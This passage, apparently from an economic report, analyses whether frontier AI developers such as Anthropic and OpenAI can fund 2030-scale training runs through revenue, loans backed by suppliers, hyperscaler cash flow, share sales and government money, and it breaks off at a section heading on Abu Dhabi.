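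Kumar and Manning's forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP is safer, because a model can fall well short of 10^26 and still count. Developers released about 15 such models a year between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of Epoch AI's list. Reaching the low end of the forecast, 103 models by the end of 2028, would take only 20 a year from then on, while the high end would take almost 80 a year.

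Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a count based on a relative compute threshold could also miss developers that match the leaders' models with much smaller training runs. If another developer completed a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, as the older trend in training compute would suggest, a model would need 2 × 10^26 FLOP to come within a factor of ten. Most of that year's Claude models would fall short, including some that advanced the frontier.

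## Will revenue cover the cost?

How many developers can afford frontier training depends on how much they will earn. Anthropic's revenue now nearly covers its costs, while OpenAI spends about two dollars for every dollar it earns. Both are growing fast enough that they might afford $100 billion of research a year by 2030. But they have to order computing power long before they know whether customers will pay for it.

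### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Fast-growing companies often state their annualised revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $5 billion at the start of 2025 to $13 billion that August, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Anthropic's grew faster, from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, and to $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

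| Annualised revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Summer 2025 | $5 billion | $13 billion |
| Winter 2025–2026 | $9 billion (end of December) | Over $25 billion (February) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $47 billion (late May) | $27 billion (average for the quarter) |
| Latest figure | $81 billion (end of October) | About $50 billion (end of September) |

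OpenAI hardly grew in the spring of 2026, but its revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third. 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026) reports that sales to businesses doubled during the quarter and now make up about half of revenue. Business revenue therefore grew by about $2.5 billion and consumer revenue by about $0.8 billion.

Anthropic also earns most of its money from businesses, so the two companies increasingly compete for the same customers. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its own price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

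The two companies also count revenue differently, so Anthropic's lead is smaller than it appears in the table. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some sales made through cloud companies.

In September, Mills (2026) reported a higher figure for OpenAI in *Scoop*, nearly $70 billion in annual recurring revenue. This can't be ordinary annualised revenue, because OpenAI would then have earned $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in July and August together, less per month than in the second quarter. The $70 billion may include partners' sales or contracts that had not yet produced revenue.

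### Revenue beside the compute bill

Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures Sacra took from the prospectus. That fell to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58 cents in the third.

The rise helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing bought at short notice, but the third quarter also included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year, so customers are already paying for most of its research.

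OpenAI is further from that point. A quarter of its planned $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is $12.5 billion, or $1.25 for every dollar of third-quarter revenue. Counting all costs, it spent about $2.09 per dollar of revenue that quarter. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue. Its revenue is growing faster than its costs in percentage terms, but its loss widened from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third.

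### How fast will revenue grow?

In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that since each company first reached $1 billion of annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. At those rates, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. Epoch AI warned that this was an aggressive way to forecast, because growth often slows as companies get larger. Anthropic's growth already seemed to be slowing, to sevenfold a year since July 2025.

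Anthropic did overtake OpenAI in the second quarter, but its growth was very uneven. Between the end of 2025 and late May 2026, its annualised revenue grew at a rate equivalent to about 50-fold a year. It then rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion at the end of October, a rate of roughly 2.4-fold a year. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns growth may slow sharply. OpenAI's growth has been steadier over longer periods. From February to September, it was equivalent to about 3.3-fold a year, almost the rate Epoch AI had measured.

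Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* assumed that developers' revenue would keep tripling every year and pass "hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030". So far, revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than that. Their combined annualised revenue rose from about $18 billion in the summer of 2025 to $131 billion by the autumn of 2026, compared with the roughly $67 billion that tripling every year would have produced.

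But their costs are also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 2.4-fold a year and its compute spending fourfold, the spending would exceed revenue in about a year. Anthropic would have to slow its spending growth well before 2030 unless its revenue growth sped up again.

### The break-even revenue

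A developer first has to pay the cost of serving its customers. The share of revenue left after that is its gross margin, and research has to come out of it. If research compute costs $100 billion a year and the gross margin is 60%, the developer needs:

- $100 billion ÷ 0.6 ≈ $167 billion of revenue a year

This leaves nothing for staff, marketing, taxes or profit. If staff and other costs came to $30 billion, the developer would need $217 billion.

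The revenue a developer needs to pay for research depends heavily on its gross margin. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter. At that margin, a developer would need $227 billion of revenue to cover $100 billion of research.

The prospectus, published later, suggests a higher margin. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or at most about 18% of its revenue. That would leave a margin of more than 80% before cloud partners' commissions and other selling costs. At an 80% margin, the developer in the example would need only $125 billion in revenue. The example's 60% is therefore a reasonable middle value, though price cuts could push the actual margin down.

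To reach $167 billion, Anthropic would have to double its present annualised revenue, and OpenAI would have to more than triple its own. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* notes that $65 billion was a third of what Anthropic had projected for 2028, which implies a projection of about $195 billion, more than the $167 billion required.

Investors are counting on even more revenue. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May made sense only if the company had revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. That would leave $138 billion to $225 billion for research and everything else. Anthropic has since sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in its share offering. If the revenue needed to justify the valuation rises in proportion, it is now $500 billion to $650 billion.

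### How many such developers could the market hold?

Forecasts of AI revenue in 2030 differ more than tenfold, and few of them measure exactly what frontier developers will earn. Three of them give a sense of the range:

- Low: Gartner, a research and advisory firm, forecasts an AI cloud market of $267 billion by 2030, according to Sellers (2026), in *Neocloud Providers Will Capture 20% of the $267 Billion AI Cloud Market*. Cloud revenue isn't the same as developers' revenue, but the figure can stand for a future in which OpenAI and Anthropic only double their current total.
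- Middle: Anthropic earns what PitchBook thought its May valuation required, and keeps its present 62% share of the two companies' combined revenue. Together they then earn $560 billion to $730 billion, or about $640 billion.
- High: the two companies' revenue triples every year until the start of 2030 and reaches $4.3 trillion.

If every developer spends $100 billion a year on research compute, each market can support this many:

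| Forecast | Market | If gross margins stay at 60% | If competition lowers margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $267 billion | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | $640 billion | 3 | 2 |
| High | $4.3 trillion | 25 | 6 |

The third column divides the market by $167 billion. The result is too high because it ignores price competition, which the last column accounts for using the entry model from earlier. Revenue that Google and others earn from AI would add to the middle and high forecasts. Staff and marketing costs would reduce the number of developers in all three forecasts.

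The high forecast is hard to believe. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects revenue from all AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030. Even if that is a yearly figure, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take nearly all of it to meet the high forecast. Developers in a market of that size would also spend far more than $100 billion each to compete, so 25 of them would not survive.

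The middle forecast requires the two companies' revenue to grow about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than it has recently. Under that forecast, two or three developers could pay for their own research, close to Amodei's "three, maybe four".

### Ordering computing before the revenue arrives

Revenue could be high enough in 2030 to cover the cost and still arrive too late, because developers have to order data centre capacity before they have the customers to pay for it. A data centre takes a year or two to build, and its owner usually wants a long contract before starting.

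In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei described the danger of ordering too much computing. A company whose revenue had grown tenfold a year might expect to earn $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 and order computing to match. If it earned $800 billion instead, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Reaching $1 trillion a year late would be even worse. He therefore buys less computing than the past trend would justify, even though Anthropic may sometimes be unable to serve all its customers as a result.

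The risk depends on how fast the developer expects to grow. Suppose it expects revenue to grow g-fold a year and commits a fraction c of its expected revenue to compute. If the growth comes a year late, its actual revenue is the expected amount divided by g. It can then pay the compute bill from revenue only if c is less than 1 ÷ g:

| Expected yearly growth | Largest share of expected revenue it can safely commit |
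|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10% |
| 3-fold | 33% |
| 2-fold | 50% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% |

Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter. If it committed to spending the same share of the revenue it expected a year later, and it expected revenue to grow more than 1.7-fold, a one-year delay in that growth would leave revenue below the compute bill. Its savings, about $132 billion at the end of September, would help it survive such a year.

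Anthropic's existing contracts require slower growth than it has had so far. According to Sacra, it must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, which its annualised revenue in October would cover without further growth. It expects to pay another $378 billion by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. Its annualised revenue would have to rise by a little over 40% to cover that, and by more to pay its staff as well. But Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, which would raise the amount it has to earn.

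At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about a fifth of what Anthropic owed suppliers for the next year alone. Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter. Customers can switch to OpenAI much faster than Anthropic can end a data centre lease.

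Ordering too little compute is also expensive, because a developer that runs short has to rent more at whatever price suppliers ask, as Anthropic did in the third quarter. This reduces profits for a few quarters, while an order several times too large can end the company. A careful developer will therefore tend to order too little, and may fall behind a competitor that took a bigger risk and was right.

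### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

The companies that own data centres face the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2026, Gartner (2026) estimated that they would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return on capital. In the same announcement, Gartner forecast that no more than $3.6 trillion of AI revenue could be attributed to those data centres (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*), which leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion.

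Gartner assumes AI companies will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. It also assumes that most companies selling AI own little of the hardware, so its owners earn less than half of all AI revenue. If spending continues as planned, Gartner expects the 12% return no earlier than the end of 2032. Owners might have to write down (reduce the recorded value of) more than $3.5 trillion of assets by the end of 2030.

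Part of the gap comes from the cut-off date. A data centre that opens in 2030 will earn most of its revenue later, but Gartner appears to count its full cost against revenue through 2030. Hong gives total capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. One possible split is $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026 and then a steady rise from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2030. In that case, if owners write everything off over five years, they will have written off only about $3.6 trillion by the end of 2030.

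The revenue Gartner forecasts would just cover that wear, leaving nothing for electricity, interest or profit. The owners would still have a serious problem, but a smaller one than $4.9 trillion suggests. They would still own assets valued at nearly $4 trillion in their accounts. The dispute is about whether customers will pay enough after 2030 to justify that value.

Gartner may also miss some of the benefits, since the advertising that Meta sells with the help of AI probably doesn't count as "enterprise and consumer AI revenue". Rent from developers is easier to identify. Anthropic alone has promised its suppliers about $448 billion by the end of 2030, equal to 12% of Gartner's $3.6 trillion, but its ability to pay depends on its own sales.

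The consulting firm Bain had recently reached a conclusion similar to Gartner's, according to *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also warned that some computing could end up stranded, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026).

In a glut, owners of empty data centres would charge less rent, which would help a newcomer with little money. But Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds, the smaller specialised cloud companies, to lose their independence by 2030. Developers would then have fewer suppliers, and the largest remaining ones would be companies with AI models of their own.

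### Developers with little AI revenue

China's six leading AI firms now have combined annualised AI revenue of about $13 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. That averages $2.2 billion per firm. Epoch AI divides the revenue into consumer apps, access to models, projects for businesses and governments, licence fees, and indirect income from cloud services and advertising.

With a 60% gross margin, $2.2 billion of revenue could pay for $1.3 billion of research compute a year. That would buy at least three training runs of 10^26 FLOP at current prices, but Anthropic spends about 15 times as much on research compute. Smaller firms have less to spend. The spending shares in Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* imply that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, which is about the lowest estimated price of a single run of 10^26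 FLOP.

Alibaba and ByteDance can cover AI losses from their other businesses. Independent developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai have to persuade investors to cover theirs, and they have far less revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Paying with profits from other businesses

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon don't need their AI models to break even on their own. If a company spends $100 billion a year on research and covers half of it with advertising or cloud profit, it has to earn only the other $50 billion from AI. At a 60% gross margin, that takes $83 billion of AI revenue instead of $167 billion. The company can also earn a return without selling the model, such as by using it to improve a search engine or choose better advertisements.

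Gartner thinks the largest cloud companies could plausibly fund their AI investments from other revenue for years, but Epoch AI's figures suggest they can't keep increasing those investments this way. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

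Most of that money pays for data centres that also serve cloud customers. A research budget of $100 billion would be only 13% of the projected total for 2026, so Google or Meta could protect its frontier research by building less for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business to cut, and Anthropic expects to rent some of the data centres that Google would then leave unbuilt.

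## Will investors and lenders pay for the rest?

Investors and lenders have paid for far more computing than OpenAI or Anthropic could have bought from revenue. Lenders will lend against a developer's promise to pay rent for years if a financially stronger company covers part of the risk. No default or downturn has tested this arrangement yet. The largest cloud companies, which support much of it, now spend more on data centres than their businesses bring in.

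### How Anthropic got a gigawatt of chips on credit

In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue, yet it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly all of that sum to loans from outside investors, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centres. The lenders agreed to much of this borrowing in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

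The larger loan pays for more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. It works in four steps:

1. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, together with Blackstone and several banks, commit the $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform. This is a special purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction.
2. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It receives the money in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware that secures it.
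3. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and repays the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and profits from their sale, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to a reported $29 billion.

Anthropic therefore needs only enough money to rent the chips, not to buy them. If the rent had to cover repaying the whole loan over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, it would be about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but only a tenth of its annualised revenue by October 2026.

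### What Broadcom's promise is worth

The loan has three parts, called tranches, which differ in risk:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Place in the queue for repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Ahead of B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Ahead of B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Tranche B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI notes that the backstop is worth at most this much to investors, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

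Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $20 billion to the A lenders and $4 billion to the B lenders:

- If the chips sell for $22 billion, the A lenders recover everything and the B lenders get $2 billion. Broadcom pays nothing.
- If the chips sell for $12 billion, all of it goes to the A lenders and Broadcom pays them the missing $8 billion. The B lenders lose everything.

In the first case, the A lenders' repayment priority is enough to protect them. They would therefore have accepted less than 8.5% even without Broadcom, so the backstop accounts for only part of the gap.

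This limit applies to the interest rate, but the backstop may have mattered more for the size of the loan. Investors lent only 13% of the money without it, and they might have refused to lend the other $30 billion on those terms. An 8.5% rate on the whole loan would raise the yearly rent in the earlier example only from $8.2 billion to $8.8 billion, so a developer without a backstop could probably afford the extra interest if it could find the lenders.

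### Borrowing for the buildings

The $15.2 billion for data centres follows the same pattern at five sites:

| Site | Company behind the project | Capacity for computing equipment | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 megawatts | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 megawatts | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 megawatts | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 megawatts | $3.3 billion |
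| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 megawatts | $5.7 billion |

TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 began as bitcoin miners, so they had experience of securing large power connections. At each site a separate project company borrows the money, builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses, on terms that vary by site.

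At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. The debt still carries 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche of the chip loan. Epoch AI suspects that lenders worry about construction delays and about the limits of Google's support, which starts for each building only when its lease begins.

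The data centre loans average $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Adding $34.5 billion for a gigawatt of chips gives about $45 billion, close to the typical cost of a gigawatt of server power. So lenders seem to have supplied most of the money for both the data centres and the chips.

Suppliers also lend to Anthropic directly, but the loans are expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can pay chip rent with money borrowed from Broadcom, with the 9% interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $65 billion. Google can also make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose some of that money if its sales disappoint.

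### Who else could borrow on these terms?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing, at least if established suppliers keep accepting part of the risk. Few developers have such suppliers, so finance may still limit how many can afford frontier training.

OpenAI probably qualifies, because Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first deal of a platform meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for frontier labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Google and Meta can borrow on their own credit, and so can SpaceX, though it already has large debts.

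A smaller independent developer would find it much harder to raise the money. The $2 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025 would cover three months' rent on Anthropic's gigawatt of chips. Anthropic's revenue in late 2025 looks small now, but it was still four times what China's leading AI firms earn on average today. A supplier could still back a smaller company, but it would be risking billions of dollars on a customer less likely to pay.

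Such a developer could instead rent from a cloud company that has already found a guarantor. In a sponsored article in The Information, Marc Boroditsky of the cloud company Nebius said that Meta had agreed to buy any chip capacity Nebius could not sell to others. Nebius can therefore borrow on Meta's credit and rent the chips to start-ups. This gives more companies access to computing, but a start-up still has to outbid other customers and isn't guaranteed hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

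Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said in the same article that capital markets would always finance contracts with "investment-grade" customers (those with strong credit ratings). Robbins has an interest in reassuring lenders, but credit ratings are a good guide to who can borrow. Lenders have plenty of money for a developer that has a strong rating or is backed by a company with one.

### Does the evidence reach 2030?

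The loans in Epoch AI's study add up to about $50 billion, or 6% of the $895 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend. Financing 20 gigawatts of chips at the same price would take about $690 billion. If Broadcom backed all of it on the terms of the first deal, it would promise to cover up to $580 billion of losses, though that maximum would shrink as developers paid their rent.

The backstop protects lenders only if Broadcom can pay. Broadcom sells AI chips, so a slump that made Anthropic default would probably also cut Broadcom's sales and the chips' resale value. The lenders' three protections could therefore all weaken at the same time. One successful deal is not enough to tell how lenders would price that risk across 20 gigawatts.

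Lenders will also have little experience with chip leases when they decide whether to finance 2030 training runs. To have a data centre ready for a run in early 2030, a developer has to arrange the money in 2028, when the first chip leases will be about two years old. If Anthropic has paid on time, later loans could become larger and cheaper, as Epoch AI expects. A single large default before then could close the market to everyone without a top credit rating.

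Analysts don't expect hyperscalers' capital spending to keep growing at its recent pace. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it nearly doubling in 2026 and reaching about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If chip performance per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the hyperscalers' 2030 budget would buy about 2.4 times as much computing as their 2027 budget. At its recent growth rate, Anthropic's compute spending would increase 64-fold over the same three years.

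If the analysts are right, a lack of funding will limit the size of frontier training runs well before 2030, even if it doesn't today. That wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of developers. If lenders limit every developer equally, none can outspend the others, and the cost of keeping up stops rising. The number falls when some developers can still raise money and others can't.

### The cloud companies are running out of spare cash

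Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. For years the hyperscalers had enough of it to build data centres without outside money. Epoch AI forecast that five of them, including Oracle, would use it up around the third quarter of 2026. The forecast extends trends from mid-2023 to early 2026, when their capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and their operating cash flow grew 23%.

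That happened on schedule. 王馨霖 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives the third-quarter results for four of the companies:

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When Epoch AI's trend turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

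Together the four spent $26 billion more than they took in. That excludes Oracle, whose spending had already passed its cash flow on the trend. Meta's cash flow turned negative a year ahead of its trend. Alphabet's third-quarter figure includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and money tied up in chips it plans to sell, but its cash flow was already negative in the second quarter.

All of these companies remain profitable because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its life, even though they have to pay the builders now. Part of Microsoft's surplus arose because other companies delivered capacity late, so it spent less than planned.

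Spending will rise again next year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the four companies' combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion and thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet said its spending would "increase significantly". Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reports that Alphabet alone is expected to spend $300 billion, up from $200 billion in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that Meta gave no figure for 2027 but expects to keep "investing aggressively".

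王馨霖 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. That recovery would be much easier if spending levelled off after 2027, as analysts predict, than if OpenAI and Anthropic persuaded their suppliers to keep multiplying capacity.

The hyperscalers are already using money from outside investors and lenders. Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of shares in June. Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. It is also using the same kind of deal as Anthropic for data centres in Louisiana and Texas. According to Fitzgerald, Meta will pay 20% of the data centres' expected $41 billion cost and then lease them from 2028 and 2029.

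Investors have started to object. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% after its October results, their largest one-day fall since the company went public, and Meta's fell 7%. *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them* (Hoffman, 2026) predicts that only shareholders will end the spending. But the founders of Meta and Alphabet control most of the votes in their companies, so other shareholders can sell their stock but can't make the companies stop. This makes Alphabet and Meta more likely to remain at the frontier than their cash flow alone would suggest.

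### Selling shares

Selling shares suits a risky developer better than borrowing, because it never has to repay the money. Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026 showed how much investors would pay. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company set the price at $83, above its expected range, and increased the offering to 980 million shares. That price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and were trading at around $95 that afternoon.

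SpaceX had set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion. That rose to $85.7 billion after the banks running the sale used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

OpenAI has not gone public yet, but it filed confidentially for an offering in June (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). A month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out 2026, citing the company's safety work (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026).

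Private investors are still willing to fund OpenAI in the meantime. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described a round that had grown to $15 billion within a week, according to *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The $15 billion would cover OpenAI's losses for only about four months at the third-quarter rate, so the company will need much more money, whether from a listing, lenders or its existing backers.

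Including Alphabet's June sale, the four companies raised about $267 billion from shareholders in six months. That is only about a quarter of what the hyperscalers may spend in 2027.

How much a developer can raise this way depends on its share price. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $100 billion by selling new shares worth 6.7% of the company. At $300 billion, it would have to sell shares worth a third of the company. A fall in the share price can therefore make research unaffordable even if the developer's technology and customers haven't changed. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Krudy that the opening valuation was "too rich for our tastes", given how little anyone knows about the size of the market or Anthropic's ability to defend its position.

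### Wheeler's railroad scenario

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, expects a crash to help the largest companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, November 2026), he compares AI with the American railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their failed rivals.

US railroad companies borrowed heavily to build ahead of demand, and crashes followed in 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s. Most of these crashes began with the railroads, according to an interview by the journalist Derek Thompson. After the crash of 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track became insolvent. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled around two-thirds of the track.

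Anthropic's loans show how this could happen in AI. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease on the chips. If Fluidstack then failed too, Google could take over the lease at Lake Mariner and use the building for its own laboratory. Anthropic would then lose its capacity to its suppliers, one of which is also a competitor, through the same promises that let it borrow so much.

If a developer fails, whether the number of developers falls depends on who buys it. If Google or Meta bought Anthropic, two frontier developers would probably become one. If Amazon bought it, Anthropic could keep training and the number would stay the same, although one fewer developer would be independent.

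The buyers would have problems of their own in a crash. Alphabet has promised $924 billion of future purchases and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. A company with bills like these might rather hire a failed competitor's engineers than buy its data centres. Microsoft, which still has positive free cash flow, would be in a better position to buy.

Wheeler's main remedy is for regulators to act before the crash. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust cases brought after the harm move too slowly for technology markets. Since 2020, Wheeler has argued for a specialised federal agency that would set rules for dominant digital companies in advance. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* reports Wheeler's concern that three companies control two-thirds of American cloud computing capacity, which would leave few buyers in a crash.

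If a regulator barred Google in advance from taking over a competing developer's data centres, Google would have less reason to back the leases on them. Lenders would then charge more or refuse to lend, and the developer might never reach the frontier. A better rule might let Google take over the leases but require it to offer the capacity to other developers first.

Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges governments to prepare to refuse to bail out large technology companies. Refusing would stop taxpayers from protecting the dominant firms, but it could also speed up the failures that Wheeler fears, since OpenAI needs outside money more than Google does. Sharma, in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, prefers to enforce competition law now and opposes government stakes in AI companies, arguing that they would inflate the bubble further.

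### Could a crash let newcomers in?

A crash would also leave behind chips and data centres that somebody has already paid for. At the one-gigawatt site described earlier, the full cost is $8.5 billion a year, but electricity, staff and other running costs are only $0.9 billion. An owner with no other customers would do better to accept any rent above $0.9 billion a year than to switch the machines off. At the lowest such rent, a four-month training run would cost about $0.3 billion instead of $2.8 billion.

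The entry model from earlier shows when this would make room for more developers. In a $1 trillion market where staying at the frontier costs $100 billion a year, three can survive:

- If a crash halves both the market and the cost, the number stays at three.
- If it halves the market but cuts the cost by three-quarters, there is room for four.

Cheaper chips help only if the price of computing falls more than developers' sales do. Even then, the surviving developers can buy the same chips and run more experiments, which again raises the cost of keeping up with them.

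Timing also limits the opportunity, because data centre owners usually write off chips over five or six years, whereas railroad track lasted for decades. Robbins told The Information that CoreWeave's much older Nvidia V100 and A100 chips still earned strong returns, which suggests a newcomer could get useful work from second-hand chips. But it also means those chips won't be cheap unless demand falls sharply. A crash in 2028 could leave plenty of cheap capacity for 2030, but one in 2030 would come too late to change how many developers can afford frontier training that year.

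The newcomer would also need to raise money just after AI investors had suffered losses. Even at a quarter of today's prices, computing alone for a research programme the size of Anthropic's would cost about $5 billion a year. A crash would therefore probably leave fewer independent frontier developers while making older levels of capability cheaper for everyone else. The most likely exceptions are buyers whose funding doesn't depend on AI investors' confidence, such as governments and profitable companies in other industries.

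## Which governments could fund a frontier developer?

Several governments are rich enough to fund a frontier developer, but none has publicly committed enough money to create one. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent on compute at an annual rate of about $39 billion. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX comes closest, with plans to invest up to a quarter of that sum each year, but much of its money goes to developers already at the frontier.

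A government can take four roles in AI development. As an investor, it buys shares in an existing developer. As a host, it provides land, power or finance for data centres that developers rent. As a customer, it pays for models or computing time. As an owner, it funds an organisation that trains its own models. Ownership adds a developer directly, while investment adds one only if private investors would not have funded the company to reach the frontier, or if the company would otherwise have dropped out.

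### Abu Dhabi

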